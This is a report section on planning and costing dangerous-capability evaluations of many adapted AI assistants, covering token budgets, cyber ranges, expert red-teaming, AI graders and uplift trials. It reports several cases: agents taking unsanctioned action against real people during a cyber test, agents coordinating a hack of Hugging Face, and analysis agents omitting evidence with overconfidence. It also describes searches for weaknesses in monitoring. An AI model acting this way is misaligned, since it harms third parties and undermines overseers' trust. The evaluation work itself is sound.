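A developer choosing an agent would take the cheaper set-up, but someone testing an adapted state has less choice because the customer's software partly determines what the assistant can do. Testing all 1,000 assistants in one cheap shell would save money and make their scores easier to compare, but it could miss an ability that appears only with the customer's own tools. The assistants with the most unusual tools should therefore at least have a second run in their own software.

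### Why agent tests resist shortening

Researchers have shortened question sets 100-fold or more while still ranking models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the largest published reduction is 2- to 3.5-fold. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30 to 70% of the time, which preserved the agents' ranking even with new software and newer models.

One reason for the difference is that agent tests have few tasks. One widely used coding set has 50 and a set on reproducing scientific results has 45, so they contain much less repetition to remove than sets of thousands of quiz questions. The other reason is that each remaining task is still a long run whose outcome depends partly on chance. Stopping a run halfway can miss a success that would have come near the end.

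Ndzomga's filter also has a drawback for hazard tests: it removes the tasks that almost no agent has solved. A first success on one of those tasks would be the clearest sign that an assistant had gained a dangerous ability. A tester could keep the hardest tasks along with the mid-range ones the filter selects, but the hardest tasks are usually the most expensive to run.

### Token budgets

Testers normally stop a run at a set number of tokens, since an agent that is stuck could otherwise continue indefinitely. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this limit strongly affects the result. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

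Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five percentage points per doubling, so gaining another five points would require 100 million tokens.

The required budget depends on how long a task takes a person. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, and compared the human time for each with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. They found a power law:

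**tokens = c × (human time)^p**

where c is a constant and p is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If p is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If p is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

The best-known example is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. By the power law, a similar exercise that would take an expert 40 hours would need between 49 and 60 million tokens.

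These projections are rough, both because individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and because AISI's rounded figures (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week) rise faster than an exponent of 1 would predict. A planner can use the law to choose a first budget, then raise it if agents are still solving new tasks as they approach the limit.

Low token limits make current models look much weaker than they are. AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take humans about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that length rises to about 14 hours. A programme that used the smaller budget to save money would miss most of the tasks that matter for a danger threshold, because the limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

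A low limit can also exaggerate or hide the difference between an assistant and its base state. Suppose the base state needs 12 million tokens to break into a network, and the security firm's assistant needs 8 million because it has saved scripts. With a limit of 10 million, only the assistant succeeds, so it seems to have gained a new ability when it has only become more efficient. With a limit of 5 million, both fail and the tester sees no difference.

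Larger budgets don't help on every kind of task. AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. An agent planning a laboratory procedure gets no such feedback, so agent tasks in biology may need smaller budgets than those in cybersecurity, though AISI has not tested this.

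One long run can replace several shorter ones if the tester records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens then also gives the result for any lower limit, unless the agent knew its limit and paced itself accordingly.

### The price of 30 million tokens

The 240-step run described above uses almost exactly 30 million tokens, so its $21.50 is a reasonable price for one minimal attempt at an exercise like The Last Ones. This is consistent with AISI's runs, which had a limit of 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average, with none reaching $60.

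AISI's newest exercise, Zero Energy, is more expensive. It simulates a well-defended company network. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

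| Ten runs of one exercise | One run | One state | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens, cached | $21.50 | $215 | $215,000 |
| 30 million tokens, no caching | $244 | $2,440 | $2,440,000 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra (median) | $168 | $1,680 | $1,680,000 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra (median) | $429 | $4,290 | $4,290,000 |

Four rounds a year would cost $860,000 for the first row and $6.7 million for the third. The simulated network costs extra. If it uses ten hosted machines, each at OpenAI's price of 12 cents per 20 minutes, it would add $55 to a 15.4-hour run.

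The cost in the first row is close to the $277,000 that five passes of the virology questions would cost for 1,000 states at the cached, half-price rate. But the question set gives 1,610 answers per assistant, while the exercise gives ten successes or failures, which is very little evidence for detecting a change. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. Two equally able versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of improvement.

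A tester needs about 40 runs of each version to detect a rise from 30% to 60% with the same reliability as in the question-set calculations. Since all 1,000 assistants share one base state, the tester can run that state 400 times and then needs only 22 runs per assistant. This reduces the cost of a round from $860,000 to about $480,000. Recording how many of the 32 steps an agent completed also helps, because even a failed run then provides some information.

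### Falling prices and rising budgets

The price of any fixed level of ability is falling quickly. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, found that running a model good enough to reach a given benchmark score gets between 9 and 900 times cheaper each year. At the slowest rate, a $21.50 run would cost $2.40 a year later. In a newer comparison, on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job for 61% less. This is also a fall in price, but one pair of models on one exercise is too little evidence to update the yearly rate.

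These savings are of limited use in repeated tests because they come mostly from newer models, and a tester has to run the model that the assistant is built on. As long as the 1,000 assistants stay on GPT-6 Astra, each solution of Zero Energy will cost about $429, even though a cheaper model can now solve it.

Once the developer moves the assistants to the newer model, the old exercises become cheaper to run but may also be too easy. AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones in April 2026. By December, two models were solving a much harder exercise every time. A programme that keeps testing the limits of what its assistants can do has to move on to longer exercises with larger budgets, so its spending rises even as the old exercises get cheaper. Cottier's talk put the cost of thorough and timely testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year. Going by the table, a single exercise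 could now cost that much.

The falling price matters more for deciding how urgent a result is. If an assistant can carry out an attack for $429 today, people with much less money may be able to do the same within a year.

### Expected cost per success

A success rate leaves out what each attempt costs. The security company Irregular proposes an additional measure in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*:

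**expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs**

A model that rarely succeeds at a cyber task can still be dangerous, because many criminals could afford to run it until it succeeds. In one cyber test, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost $224 on average. In a harder test, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

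This measure is useful for assessing attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing by failing. It is less useful for an attack on a single well-defended system, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars.

For adapted states, the measure can detect changes that don't show up in the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra already solves Zero Energy every time, so no assistant built on it can get a higher success rate, but an assistant with good notes might solve it for less. The tester would still need repeated runs to confirm that the notes lowered the cost, because costs vary widely by chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of its median cost.

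Cost per success is hard to estimate when successes are rare. Twenty failures in a row at $3.81 each cost $76, but they show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 14%. The average cost per success could therefore still be as low as about $27. A report of zero successes should include how much the tester spent.

Failed runs also cost more than successful ones, because a successful agent stops when it reaches its goal while a failing one continues until it hits the limit. In Irregular's harder test, a successful run cost $7.15, while the average run cost $40.18. Most of the 1,000 assistants will presumably fail the hardest tasks, so a planner should budget for nearly every run reaching the limit.

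### Human times and new tasks

To relate an agent's success to a danger threshold, a tester needs to know how hard the task is for people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks. They then calculated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

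Timing humans on the tasks takes substantial work, but the amount does not grow with the number of assistants tested. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, includes 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or as much as 568 hours of skilled work. Spread over 1,000 assistants, that is about half an hour each. Human times are unnecessary if a programme only tests whether an assistant has changed since release, because testers can compare the assistant with its base state.

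The cost rises as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Suppose a new set has 20 tasks that each take a person 27 hours. If three people attempted each task, the work would take 1,620 hours, and some attempts would fail, leaving the tester without completion times for them.

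Testers often estimate the longest task times instead of measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as one reason why METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28 to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So METR's data are good evidence of how fast models are improving, but weaker evidence that a particular model has passed a fixed level, which is what a danger threshold requires.

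Testers can't yet rely on AI to write new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added an open-ended task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The exercise concerned AI research, not weapons or hacking, and models may still help with parts of the work, such as setting up a simulated network. But a programme should expect to pay specialists to write its new tasks.

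AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The first models to solve it did so the first time AISI tested them. If each exercise remained useful for only one quarterly round, a programme would need about two under construction at all times.

### Secure environments and delays

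An agent that is good at breaking into simulated networks might also break into real ones, particularly when the tester has turned its safeguards off. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not resume most of its testing until around October 1.

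Before resuming, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs its tests and their environments. In a programme with quarterly rounds, a similar pause could take up most of a round.

Live monitoring also adds to the cost of each assistant tested. Ten runs of 15.4 hours on each of 1,000 assistants add up to 154,000 hours. With 1,000 copies of the exercise running at once, the round takes about six and a half days. If one person can watch 50 runs at a time, monitoring takes about 3,100 hours of staff time, or 19 people for a month. Automated monitors would reduce the staff time, but someone would still have to respond to their alarms.

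Adapted states need extra precautions. The security firm's assistant may have stored real passwords or client addresses, and it could use them during a test. The tester can replace them with invented ones in the frozen copy, but first has to find them in every assistant. Tools that need the internet are harder to handle, because disconnecting them may make the assistant score lower than it would at the customer's site, and leaving them connected carries the same risk that led AISI to stop. Simulating each outside service would avoid both problems, but 1,000 customers may use hundreds of different services, and someone would have to build a simulation of each.

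## Having experts probe a state for dangerous abilities

Question sets and agent tasks detect only the abilities that their writers thought to test. A specialist who talks to the laboratory's AI assistant can notice an unusually good answer about a failed experiment and ask follow-up questions in areas that no existing test covers. But this takes days of skilled work for each assistant, and the experts may have to repeat much of it when the assistant changes.

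### What the experts do

An exercise begins with recruiting and vetting experts. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), outside evaluators need expertise in assessing the most capable models, including the ways an evaluation can go wrong. They also need independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. In biology, they have to know enough to recognise dangerous help, and the developer has to trust them with it. Experts who test an adapted state will also read a customer's private notes, so a contract laboratory might reasonably object to someone who also works for a competitor.

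Next, the team writes threat scenarios, which describe an imagined attacker and that person's goal. Zhang argues that testers should fix these assumptions before they start, as medical researchers commit to an analysis before a trial. The proposed list covers technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a list, two experts may disagree about a transcript only because they have different attackers in mind. For example, an explanation that a professional virologist finds trivial could greatly help someone with an undergraduate degree.

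The experts then learn to use the system. The developer of a released model can help with this. For example, OpenAI suggested to SecureBio how to get the best performance out of GPT-6.2 Astra, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. To test an adapted state, the experts also need to know what the assistant has accumulated. The laboratory assistant's 50,000 tokens of notes are about 37,500 words, which would take two and a half hours to read.

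*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science tested a variant of the model without safeguards. They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for ideas. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

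For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, employees with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics drew on their own knowledge to hold highly technical conversations with an earlier OpenAI model. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help on work with both beneficial and harmful uses, although it still needed human input. SecureBio tested how much a model helps specialists, whereas OpenAI's pilot tested how much one might help newcomers. An assistant could become more or less helpful to one group without changing for the other, so a programme should use the same approach in every round.

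Writing the report takes longer than it might seem, because it has to justify a judgement without spreading dangerous knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that, for evaluations other than question sets, developers' published accounts give too little information to determine what the measured performance means. A programme has to keep full transcripts somewhere secure, because a team testing an assistant in June needs to know exactly what another team asked it in March. It is also useful to record which configurations the testers could use and when their access was too limited to assess something properly, as SecureBio does under its published rules.

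Finally, the experts compare their ratings and agree on a judgement, or record why they can't.

Recruiting and vetting experts and writing scenarios is mostly upfront work, though a programme has to repeat some of it as experts leave and threats change. The other steps recur for every state. Suppose that recruiting, vetting and briefing ten experts takes 20 hours each, and writing five scenarios takes 40 hours each. The upfront work then takes 400 hours, which is 8 hours per state if the experts probe 50 states and 80 if they probe five.

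Cybersecurity scenarios may cost much more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes the head of the testing company EquiStamp as saying that building a test around serious, unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about them, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A red-teaming scenario that relied on such a flaw would involve the same expense, and it would lose much of its value once the software's maker fixed the flaw.

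### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for a complete assessment. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and delivered its first findings on October 30. It received changed configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model. During the three working weeks, SecureBio's virologists probed the model by hand, and the team also ran question sets, agent tasks and a test of refusals.

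An early version of the model, with the external biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the safety checks of companies that make DNA. Previous pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio then had one week to test the changes and finish its report.

In this case, the change affected safeguards, not ability. The configurations shared the same underlying model, so what SecureBio had learned from the variant without safeguards should still have applied. If a programme records findings about ability separately from findings about refusals, the experts only have to repeat the work on refusals when the developer replaces a filter. New notes, tools or weights can change ability too, so the experts may have to repeat all of the work.

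A frozen copy protects the exercise from changes in the assistant's own memory, but the developer may still update the shared model or its filters. If this happens during half of all exercises, and the team then has to repeat 40% of its work, the average exercise takes 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the planned hours.

Outside testers often have less time than SecureBio had. In July 2026, some told Axios that developers were giving them much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often have to share a single, usage-capped access point with other testers.

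Suppose a shared cap allows 2 million output tokens an hour and four teams divide it equally. Each team then gets about 62 long answers an hour. At that rate, running the virology questions five times, which produces 1,610 answers, would take 26 hours, during which the team's experts could hardly use the system. Running the question sets overnight would avoid most of the conflict, but not if the team has only two or three days.

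Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these limits exist because access is voluntary and testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. A developer could more easily give testers enough time with adapted states, because no release depends on the result. METR has already moved in this direction for its broader assessments, designing the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically, regardless of public release dates.

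### Expert hours per state

Evaluators' reports on related work give a rough idea of how long experts need, though none of that work tests for hazardous capabilities. METR's *Updates* describe two searches for weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring of AI agents. One person spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems and two people spent three weeks on OpenAI's, or about 120 and 240 person-hours at 40 hours a week. The research organisation Transluce has agreed to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

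METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more intensive effort, in which three people examined how OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they worked on site for six days in total and took no payment from OpenAI. If all three worked eight hours on each of those days, they spent 144 hours on site between them. The investigation was not a capability test, and it involved far more material than an exercise on one assistant would produce.

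The estimates below are for an exercise in biology. The low estimate assumes two experts, as in OpenAI's pilot, who each work 20 hours. The high estimate assumes three experts, one for each field that SecureBio's staff covered for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each works 120 hours, the length of SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra and of METR's monitoring exercises. The 20 hours and the division of time between the steps are guesses.

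| Hours per expert | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the assistant has stored and how to use it | 4 | 16 |
| Probing | 10 | 64 |
| Writing up | 4 | 24 |
| Agreeing on a judgement | 2 | 16 |
| Total per expert | 20 | 120 |
| **Total per state** | **40 (two experts)** | **360 (three experts)** |

The high estimate is probably too high for most assistants, because SecureBio's three weeks also included automated tests and time between versions. The low estimate leaves experts little time to pursue anything unexpected. Neither estimate covers chemistry, which would need chemists. If a security firm's assistant has learned nothing about biology, testers could skip this exercise and have security specialists probe it instead.

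Assuming experts cost $150 an hour, including overheads, probing one state costs between $6,000 and $54,000. Computing adds only about $10 an hour if an expert sends 20 messages an hour, at about 50 cents each for GPT-6.2 Astra with stored notes. Even the low estimate is about 22 times the $277 cost of five passes of the virology questions at the cheapest rate.

The difference between 40 and 360 hours matters most for abilities that are hard to find. If experts come across a dangerous ability at a steady average rate, the chance that they find it is:

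**P = 1 − e^(−h ÷ m)**

where h is the total hours of probing and m is the average number of hours it takes to find the ability. The low estimate includes 20 hours of probing and the high one 192. If m is 20 hours, the short exercise finds the ability 63% of the time and the long one almost always. If m is 100 hours, the chances are 18% and 85%.

Nobody knows m in advance, so it is difficult to say what an exercise that finds nothing has ruled out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who similarly told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A short exercise is still useful for confirming a specific suspicion, such as when a screening test has flagged an assistant for its answers on one subject. The experts then know where to look, and m is much smaller.

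### How many experts a judgement needs

Experts' ratings differ enough to hide a real change in an assistant. Two chemists rated Claude Mythos 5.1 highly, and a third gave it 0. If the first two had assessed a base state and the third had assessed an assistant built on it, the assistant would have seemed to lose nearly all its ability.

Ratings differ partly because some experts are stricter than others. Suppose strictness varies between experts with a standard deviation of 1 point on the same scale of 0 to 4, and one expert's ratings of the same system vary between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.7. If different people rate the assistant and the base state, the difference between the two ratings has a variance of 2 × (1² + 0.7²) = 2.98. If the same person rates both, their strictness cancels out and the variance falls to 2 × 0.7² = 0.98.

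The formula for the size of question sets also gives the number of experts needed. To detect a rise of one point with the usual reliability, a programme needs about 24 experts in each of two groups (7.85 × 2.98) if each group rates one system, or about eight experts in total (7.85 × 0.98) if each expert rates both. Two experts who rate both can reliably detect only a rise of about two points, which is half the length of the scale. The standard deviations behind these figures are invented, but a programme can measure its own by having several experts rate the base state twice.

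The calculation suggests that a programme should keep the same experts from round to round, even if it has to pay them when there is little work. When an expert leaves, the replacement should probe the base state before probing any assistant.

It also helps if the experts don't know which system is which, because someone who expects an adapted assistant to be more dangerous may rate it that way. This is hard to arrange because the laboratory's assistant will keep mentioning its notes, which the experts have read. Having a second expert rate edited transcripts partly solves the problem, but it takes more hours and the second expert can't ask follow-up questions.

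### Using AI in place of expert hours

AI systems already do some of the red-teaming of released models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retried ways around its safeguards that earlier tests had found, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers. Automated red-teaming suits safeguard testing because it is fairly clear whether the model gave the forbidden help.

Tests of ability are harder to automate because someone has to judge whether the help would work. In SecureBio's test on evading DNA companies' checks, GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and continued to help. SecureBio judged that this can reduce the direct risk, but that the help could still apply to dangerous inputs. A grader that looked only for refusals, or only for dangerous material in the answer, could have misclassified such replies.

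AI can more safely help by drafting probes. A model could read the laboratory assistant's notes, list the subjects the assistant has learned most about, and write opening questions on each. Weak questions would waste some of the experts' time, but they could discard those and add their own. If drafting reduced preparation from four hours to two for each of two experts, it would save 4 of the 40 hours in the low estimate. The experts should still choose some subjects before they see the model's list, because seeing it first could make them less likely to probe a subject it omits.

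Using AI to grade answers would save more time, but mistakes would also be more serious. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a useful test of AI analysis on a large and unfamiliar body of evidence. It covered 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts, too much for three people to read in six days. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for analysis, which repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. The investigators made major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Grading one answer against a clear rubric is easier than reconstructing an incident, and newer models may do better. But leaving out evidence is the worst kind of error for a hazard test, because the experts never see what the grader left out.

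A programme that wants to use an AI grader should therefore measure how well it agrees with experts. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when dangerous answers are rare. If experts consider 10 of 100 answers dangerous, a grader that calls everything harmless agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)**

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share that would occur by chance. The grader that calls everything harmless has a kappa of 0. A better grader might flag six of the ten dangerous answers and four of the 90 harmless ones. It agrees with the experts on 92 answers, chance alone would give 82, and its kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. Researchers often describe a value like that as moderate agreement, yet this grader still misses four dangerous answers in ten.

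Sensitivity is therefore the more important number, and measuring it requires many dangerous answers. If a grader catches all ten dangerous answers it is tested on, we can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 74% in general. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. If one answer in ten is dangerous, experts have to grade about 590 answers to find that many. With two experts each spending five minutes on every answer, this takes about 98 hours of expert time.

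The check does not have to be repeated for each state, but it does whenever the programme changes the grading model, and perhaps when assistants begin to give different kinds of answers. The grader could substantially cut the reading for each state. Suppose an assistant produces 300 answers, which would take one expert 25 hours to read. If the grader flags 30 and the expert reads those plus a random 30 of the rest, the reading takes five hours. That saves 20 hours per state, so after five states the grader has saved as much time as the check took. The random sample gives some protection against missed answers, but if the grader passed a single dangerous answer among the other 270, the sample would have only a one in nine chance of including it.

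If experts disagree as much as the chemists did, an AI grader can't agree closely with all of them. It could still grade more consistently from March to June than they do, which would help in detecting a change. The same kind of check would also work for AI graders that assess volunteers' plans in uplift studies.

An ordinary model may refuse to grade dangerous answers, or its filters may block them, so the grader may have to be a variant without safeguards. Its operators would then have to protect it as carefully as the system under test.

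### Starting from the base state's assessment

Experts who have already assessed the base state can assess an assistant built on it in less time, because they already have the scenarios, the questions and a full set of transcripts. They can use a script to ask the assistant the same opening questions, then concentrate on the answers that differ from the base state's.

Suppose ten of the assistant's answers differ in ways that matter. If two experts each spend half an hour on every answer, the comparison takes 10 hours of expert time. Each expert also spends two hours on the assistant's notes, four hours on free probing, and an hour agreeing on and recording a judgement. The total is 24 hours instead of 40, or $3,600 instead of $6,000. This assumes that someone has reliably picked out the ten answers, which is difficult because the same model can word one answer in many ways. Repeated runs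 of the base state help with this, as they do for question sets.

The experts should focus their open-ended probing on subjects the assistant has worked on since release. An assessment of the base state could not have covered what the laboratory learned from its own failed cell cultures. If the experts only repeat the questions from that assessment, they will miss the changes most likely to matter.

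Scripted comparison also works poorly after the opening question, because a follow-up that suits the base state's reply may not suit the assistant's. Much of the value of expert red-teaming comes from these follow-ups. SecureBio's manual assessment of another pre-release model, for instance, relied on open-ended conversations. Experts have to hold such conversations again for each state.

Similar ability scores don't justify skipping the rest of the exercise. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, and saw no distinct step change in biological ability. But the early version's own refusals had almost disappeared. These were two released models rather than an assistant and its base state, but the same could happen to an assistant whose memory weakens its refusals.

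The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the first assessment. If the experts missed a dangerous ability in the base state, every assistant with the same ability will look unchanged. This can justify spending the full 360 hours on the base state, since all 1,000 assistants depend on the result and the time works out to about 20 minutes per assistant.

Experts can also miss gradual change. Suppose an assistant improves by half a point on the 0-to-4 scale each quarter. If the experts compare it only with its previous state, they may find no clear change in any round, even though it gains two points in a year. They should compare it with the original base state every time, and keep a working copy of it for as long as any assistant built on it remains in use.

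## Measuring what a state adds to people's abilities

An expert who calls the laboratory's assistant dangerous is predicting what someone else could do with it. In a human uplift study, researchers check such predictions by comparing volunteers who have the assistant with volunteers who have only ordinary tools, such as web search. Expert red-teaming lacks this comparison, so experts can overrate help that people could have found online.

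### How a randomised study works

Researchers should randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI system, which spreads skill and motivation roughly evenly between the groups. If volunteers chose for themselves, those best at using AI would probably pick it, and the result would mix their skill with the system's help. Researchers should also record in advance which outcome they will judge the result by, so that they can't later choose the one with the largest gap. Graders shouldn't know who had AI.

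The cost depends mostly on how many volunteers the study needs, how long each one works and who grades the results. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The studies they discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals instead, and the closest match is often too expensive. One researcher who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much.

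Keeping the control group from using AI also takes effort, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. To prevent this, researchers hand out restricted computers, block websites and keep the groups in separate rooms.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received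 safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues' measure, U, was therefore 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate and with AI cutting it by three-quarters.

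Other outcomes looked better for the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a gap just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help with individual steps, but the trial could not show whether this helped them finish.

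The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than anyone expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Because the control group succeeded only 6.6% of the time, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a success rate of about 12%. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Anyone planning a first trial of this kind should expect to get the success rate wrong, and should pay for a larger pilot.

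The AI group may have scored lower because of how its members used the models. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show an assistant. Adapted states could be affected in the same way, because stored notes help only if someone asks a question that retrieves them. A novice given the laboratory's assistant may never ask about failed cell cultures. Volunteers would need some training on the kind of work the assistant has done, and a group using the base state would need the same training to keep the comparison fair.

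Hong and colleagues took unusual care over blinding. Two couriers who did no grading collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the rest of the staff could not tell who had used AI. Instruments measured most of the outcomes, which kept expert grading to a minimum.

Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million in the same METR article that priced the virology questions. The trial occupied four people full-time for over a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The last session was on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. If the trial had tested the laboratory's assistant, the published result would have described a copy frozen nearly eight months earlier. A developer that paid for the trial could presumably see the result sooner, but not before the eight weeks were over.

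### What one more participant costs

The $1.9 million works out to about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, but adding one more would have cost much less. According to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed. The team would have had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and set up a laboratory even for 50 volunteers.

A volunteer who attends every session works 156 hours, which costs $3,900 at an assumed $25 an hour. Materials and sample tests might add $1,100, so each additional participant would cost $5,000. On these guesses, the 153 participants account for about $765,000 of the total, and the remaining $1.1 million or so is the fixed cost.

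Righetti also writes that, once a trial has recruited its participants, giving them another AI model to use is straightforward. This is true if the trial measures what people can do with all the available models together. To measure what the laboratory's assistant adds, a tester needs a group that uses only that assistant. Adding a group of 80 volunteers at $5,000 each would cost $400,000.

### Plans that experts have to grade

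Uplift can be studied without a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon asked people without specialist knowledge to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had experts judge whether the plans would work. Amazon invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After staff checked every registrant by hand, the study had 527 usable participants or teams (the paper uses both words).

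One group planned with web search alone, and another had an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A third planned with web search on the first day and used the model to revise its plans on the second. Amazon could therefore measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if plans made with the model were better on at least one measure of quality, by a statistically significant margin and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further on the problem, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

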